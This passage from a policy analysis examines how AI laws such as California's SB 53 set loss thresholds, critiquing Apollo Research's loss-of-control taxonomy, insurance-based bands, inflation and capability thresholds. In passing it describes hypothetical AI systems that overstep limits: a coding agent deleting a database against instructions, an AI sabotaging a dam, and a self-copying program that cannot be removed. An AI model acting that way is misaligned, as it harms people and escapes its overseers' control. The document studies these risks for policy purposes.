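Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), researchers at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, applied one of these figures to AI. They name the assessment as their source, so the borrowing is documented, but it is in a research report rather than a law. SB 53 uses the same $1 billion figure as the assessment's threshold for cyberattacks on data. No document connects the two, so the match does not show that the law borrowed the figure.

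Their subject was loss of control, which broadly means that people can no longer reliably direct an AI system or shut it down. Definitions vary so much that some could include a coding agent that deletes a database against instructions, while others cover only situations with no clear way to regain control. Stix and colleagues therefore proposed three degrees:

- deviation, which does limited harm and is easy to contain;
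- bounded loss of control, which does great damage but which people can eventually contain, perhaps at great cost;
- strict loss of control, which is permanent and affects all of humanity, as extinction would.

"The Loss of Control Playbook" uses an economic threshold of about $1.4 billion to separate "deviation" from "bounded loss of control". It takes the highest economic threshold in the 2011 US Strategic National Risk Assessment, $1 billion for cyberattacks on data, and adjusts it for inflation.

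They then reviewed 130 works to see where the scenarios in the existing literature would fall. They found 40 scenarios of loss of control, but only 12 had enough detail to estimate the cost. Of those 12, four ended in human extinction, two involved engineered pandemics, two involved the disruption of critical infrastructure, and one each involved war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and mass manipulation. For half of the 12, they used a published estimate for a similar disaster, and for the rest they made rough calculations. The costs ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion. They classed the four extinction scenarios as strict loss of control and the other eight as bounded.

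All 12 scenarios lie above the $1.4 billion line. The smallest loss among them is about 21 times that amount, so Stix and colleagues could have put the line at $140 million or $20 billion and sorted every scenario the same way. The exercise supports a distinction between mishaps and disasters, but it doesn't show where one ends and the other begins. The researchers say that none of their boundaries is exact, but they infer from the gap that the term "loss of control" should not cover smaller events. That inference seems too strong, since people who write scenarios about AI usually set out to describe disasters.

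Different thresholds can also lead to oddly different classifications of the same deadly event. Suppose an AI system sabotaged a dam, killing three people and doing $20 million of damage. The 2011 assessment would classify this as a national-level event, because a cyberattack with physical effects needs to cause only one death to qualify. The Apollo taxonomy's economic threshold would make it a deviation, the category for limited harm.

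A second difficulty is measuring persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the AI system and the harm it has started. Stix and colleagues meant to plot severity on one axis and persistence on the other. They argue that economic cost can stand for both, because longer blackouts, heatwaves and recessions generally cost more. But they could not estimate the cost of persistence separately, so they used the same figure for both axes. Every scenario therefore lies on a diagonal line, and the second axis adds no information.

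The cost of a failure may not reflect how hard it is to stop. A trading system might lose $5 billion in ten minutes before somebody switched it off, while a program that copied itself from computer to computer might do only $50 million of damage a year but be impossible to remove. Judged by cost, the trading error is a bounded loss of control and the self-copying program is a deviation, though most people would say that the program was the one out of control.

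The researchers acknowledge that economic impact may not be the best measure, and suggest that others might score the effect on each person's health or wellbeing instead. They also suspect that extinction is over-represented because it is unusually easy to price. Their top figure of $550 trillion is about $67,000 per living person, whereas American regulators usually value preventing a single death at more than $10 million. Extinction would top the scale at either price, but the gap is a good reason not to treat the dollar figures as measurements.

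### How much private insurers can pay

A threshold can also depend on who could pay for the loss. Trout and colleagues divide AI disasters into rough bands on this basis. They say that insurers define a catastrophe as an unlikely event that costs roughly hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Private insurers could pay for catastrophes up to the low tens of billions, though the largest of these would strain them. Trout and colleagues call the risks above that level societal-scale risks, and their examples include the collapse of critical infrastructure and an attack with a biological weapon. They consider these risks almost uninsurable by private companies and expect governments to provide most of the money.

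This is close to the disaster agencies' test, with the insurance market in place of the town or state. It puts SB 53's $1 billion, and the $3 billion cyberattack imagined at the beginning, well within what the private market could absorb. The attacks of September 11, 2001 fit the bands fairly well: they cost insurers $32.5 billion, and terrorism cover then almost disappeared. But one event is weak evidence for where a boundary lies, and the market's capacity changes over time. The bands also describe what insurers could pay in principle, whereas the AI policies on sale in early 2026 had limits of $50 million or less.

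Trout and colleagues also warn that the size of a loss depends on what is counted. In their worst case, a disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage reduces American GDP by dozens of times that amount, several trillion dollars over five years, because insurers withdraw cover, companies stop adopting AI, regulators react and investors sell. Direct damage is the better basis for a legal threshold because investigators can trace it to an event, whereas economists would argue for years about how much of a recession an AI accident had caused. But a legislature that uses direct damage should expect the full cost to be higher, perhaps much higher.

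### Inflation lowers the threshold

The adjustment from $1 billion to $1.4 billion reflects 14 years of inflation. If prices rise at the same pace after 2025, SB 53's $1 billion threshold will be worth about $710 million in 2025 dollars by 2039, and the law will cover more events without legislators voting to expand it. An accident that destroys $800 million of property today would fall below the threshold, but an identical one in 2039 would cost $1.12 billion and exceed it.

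Inflation has eroded PCS's $25 million threshold, which would be above $45 million if it had kept up with consumer prices since 2001. A data company can tolerate this, because it mainly means assigning catastrophe numbers to a few more storms. In a law that also has a threshold of 50 people, inflation means that a smaller real financial loss counts the same as harm to 50 people.

The usual remedy for inflation is to adjust the figure every year, as Swiss Re does and as a draft of SB 1047 would have done. California officials already review SB 53's computing and revenue tests annually and could publish an adjusted loss figure at the same time. The main argument against adjusting is that the states have only just agreed on $1 billion, and if California adjusted it and New York didn't, developers would soon have to work with two figures. That inconvenience seems small, but so does the effect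 of inflation, at least for now. Inflation changes a threshold by a few percent a year, while the definitions in the table differ by a factor of more than 10,000.

Even an inflation-adjusted threshold would become easier to reach as a country builds more houses and data centres, because the same earthquake or cyberattack could then destroy more property in real terms.

### When the top class has no upper limit

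Suppose a developer has money to fix only one of two dangers. The first has a 1% chance of killing 2,000 people, and the second has a 0.01% chance of killing 2 million. The expected number of deaths is 20 for the first and 200 for the second. But both are "catastrophic" under SB 53 and on the British scale, so a developer that looked only at the class and the likelihood would fix the first.

On the 2026 grid in the UK government's risk register, the pandemic scenario, with about 840,000 deaths, is in the same square as a failure of the water supply.

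A single class is reasonable for planners, because both risks already receive the highest priority and officials read the full scenario as well as the score. It also avoids false precision when nobody can say whether a disaster would kill 20,000 people or 200,000. It is harder to defend in a law that relies on companies to rank their own dangers, because SB 53's definition gives them no basis for ranking the second danger as worse.

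### Adding levels

Officials could distinguish between larger disasters by extending the deaths scale in the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) above 1,000 in the same fivefold steps. An event with 2,000 deaths would still score 5, but one with 2 million would score 9. The register's pandemic scenario would also score 9 for deaths, but its estimated cost of £1.9 trillion would score only 7 on a similarly extended economic scale, because that scale rises in tenfold steps.

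Each extra level adds a boundary that lawyers can argue over and a company can shade its estimate around. The levels can also be finer than the evidence supports. To avoid false precision, the Department of Homeland Security compared risks only to within an order of magnitude, and fivefold steps are narrower than that. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the 2026 British register rates the impact of a digital outage as anywhere from moderate to catastrophic. On the register's indicator for deaths, that range runs from 41 to more than 1,000.

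Levels are worth these drawbacks only if something different happens at each one. In China, the class of an accident determines which level of government investigates it. For AI, a higher level could require an outside review of the developer's safety measures, or an earlier warning to the authorities. Two or three widely spaced levels, such as 50, 5,000 and 500,000 deaths, would be enough for that, and a rough forecast would usually be enough to tell which one applies.

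Anterola and colleagues grade models by what they can do instead of how much harm they might cause. For cyberattacks, they propose minimum thresholds that would apply to every developer. A model reaches the lowest threshold when it completes an entire simulated attack on a company network. Higher thresholds cover finding unknown software flaws without help and breaking into well-defended targets. The developer would have to add safeguards at each threshold.

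A developer can test for these before anybody is hurt, which is a large advantage over counting deaths. But a model that fails ten times out of ten with a fixed computing budget may succeed with a larger one, so the rule has to specify the budget. Two successes in ten attempts are also consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Anterola and colleagues try to guard against a lucky result by requiring the lower end of this interval to be above zero, but with their statistical method a single success is enough to meet that requirement, so it adds no protection.

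Capability levels don't remove the need for a loss threshold either. Whether a completed attack on a simulated network justifies extra safeguards depends on how much damage a real attack could do.

### What a legislature would need to know

A legislature should start by considering what the loss threshold will trigger. The threshold can be low for sending a short confidential report, because an unnecessary report does little harm, but it should be much higher for delaying a model's release. SB 53 uses one definition of catastrophic risk for everything from published safety plans to incident reports, so its figure is unlikely to suit all of them.

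The next step is to estimate how many events each possible threshold would include. Suppose regulators recorded 1,000 AI incidents over five years that cost more than $1 million, 100 that cost more than $10 million and 10 that cost more than $100 million. If the pattern continued at higher losses, they would expect about two above $500 million and one above $1 billion. Lowering the threshold from $1 billion to $500 million would then add about one catastrophe every five years. The pattern might not continue, because the largest disasters can have causes that never appear among the small ones. But even this much data would let a legislature roughly compare the thresholds.

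It would also help to know whether a different figure would change what developers do. On the estimates by Anterola and colleagues, which they offer only as an illustration, a developer that wanted to keep the added harm from cyberattacks below $1 billion a year would have to cut misuse to about 1.5% of its level with public access. For $500 million the figure is 0.74%. By their estimates, public access fails both limits and vetted access passes both, so the choice between $500 million and $1 billion makes no difference. (SB 53's own figure applies to a single incident, not a year's total.)

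The exact threshold matters more after an event than before it. If a developer can forecast deaths only to within a factor of ten, a scenario with a central estimate of 100 deaths could kill anywhere from 10 to 1,000 people, and it hardly matters whether the legal threshold is 50 or 100. Once investigators have counted 70 dead, that difference determines whether the event meets the threshold. A legislature could therefore ask developers to assess harms well below the threshold, and use the exact number only to decide which past events count.

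Legislators should publish their reasons for the figure. If they chose 50 deaths because a typical region's hospitals can't handle more, a later legislature could check whether that was still true.
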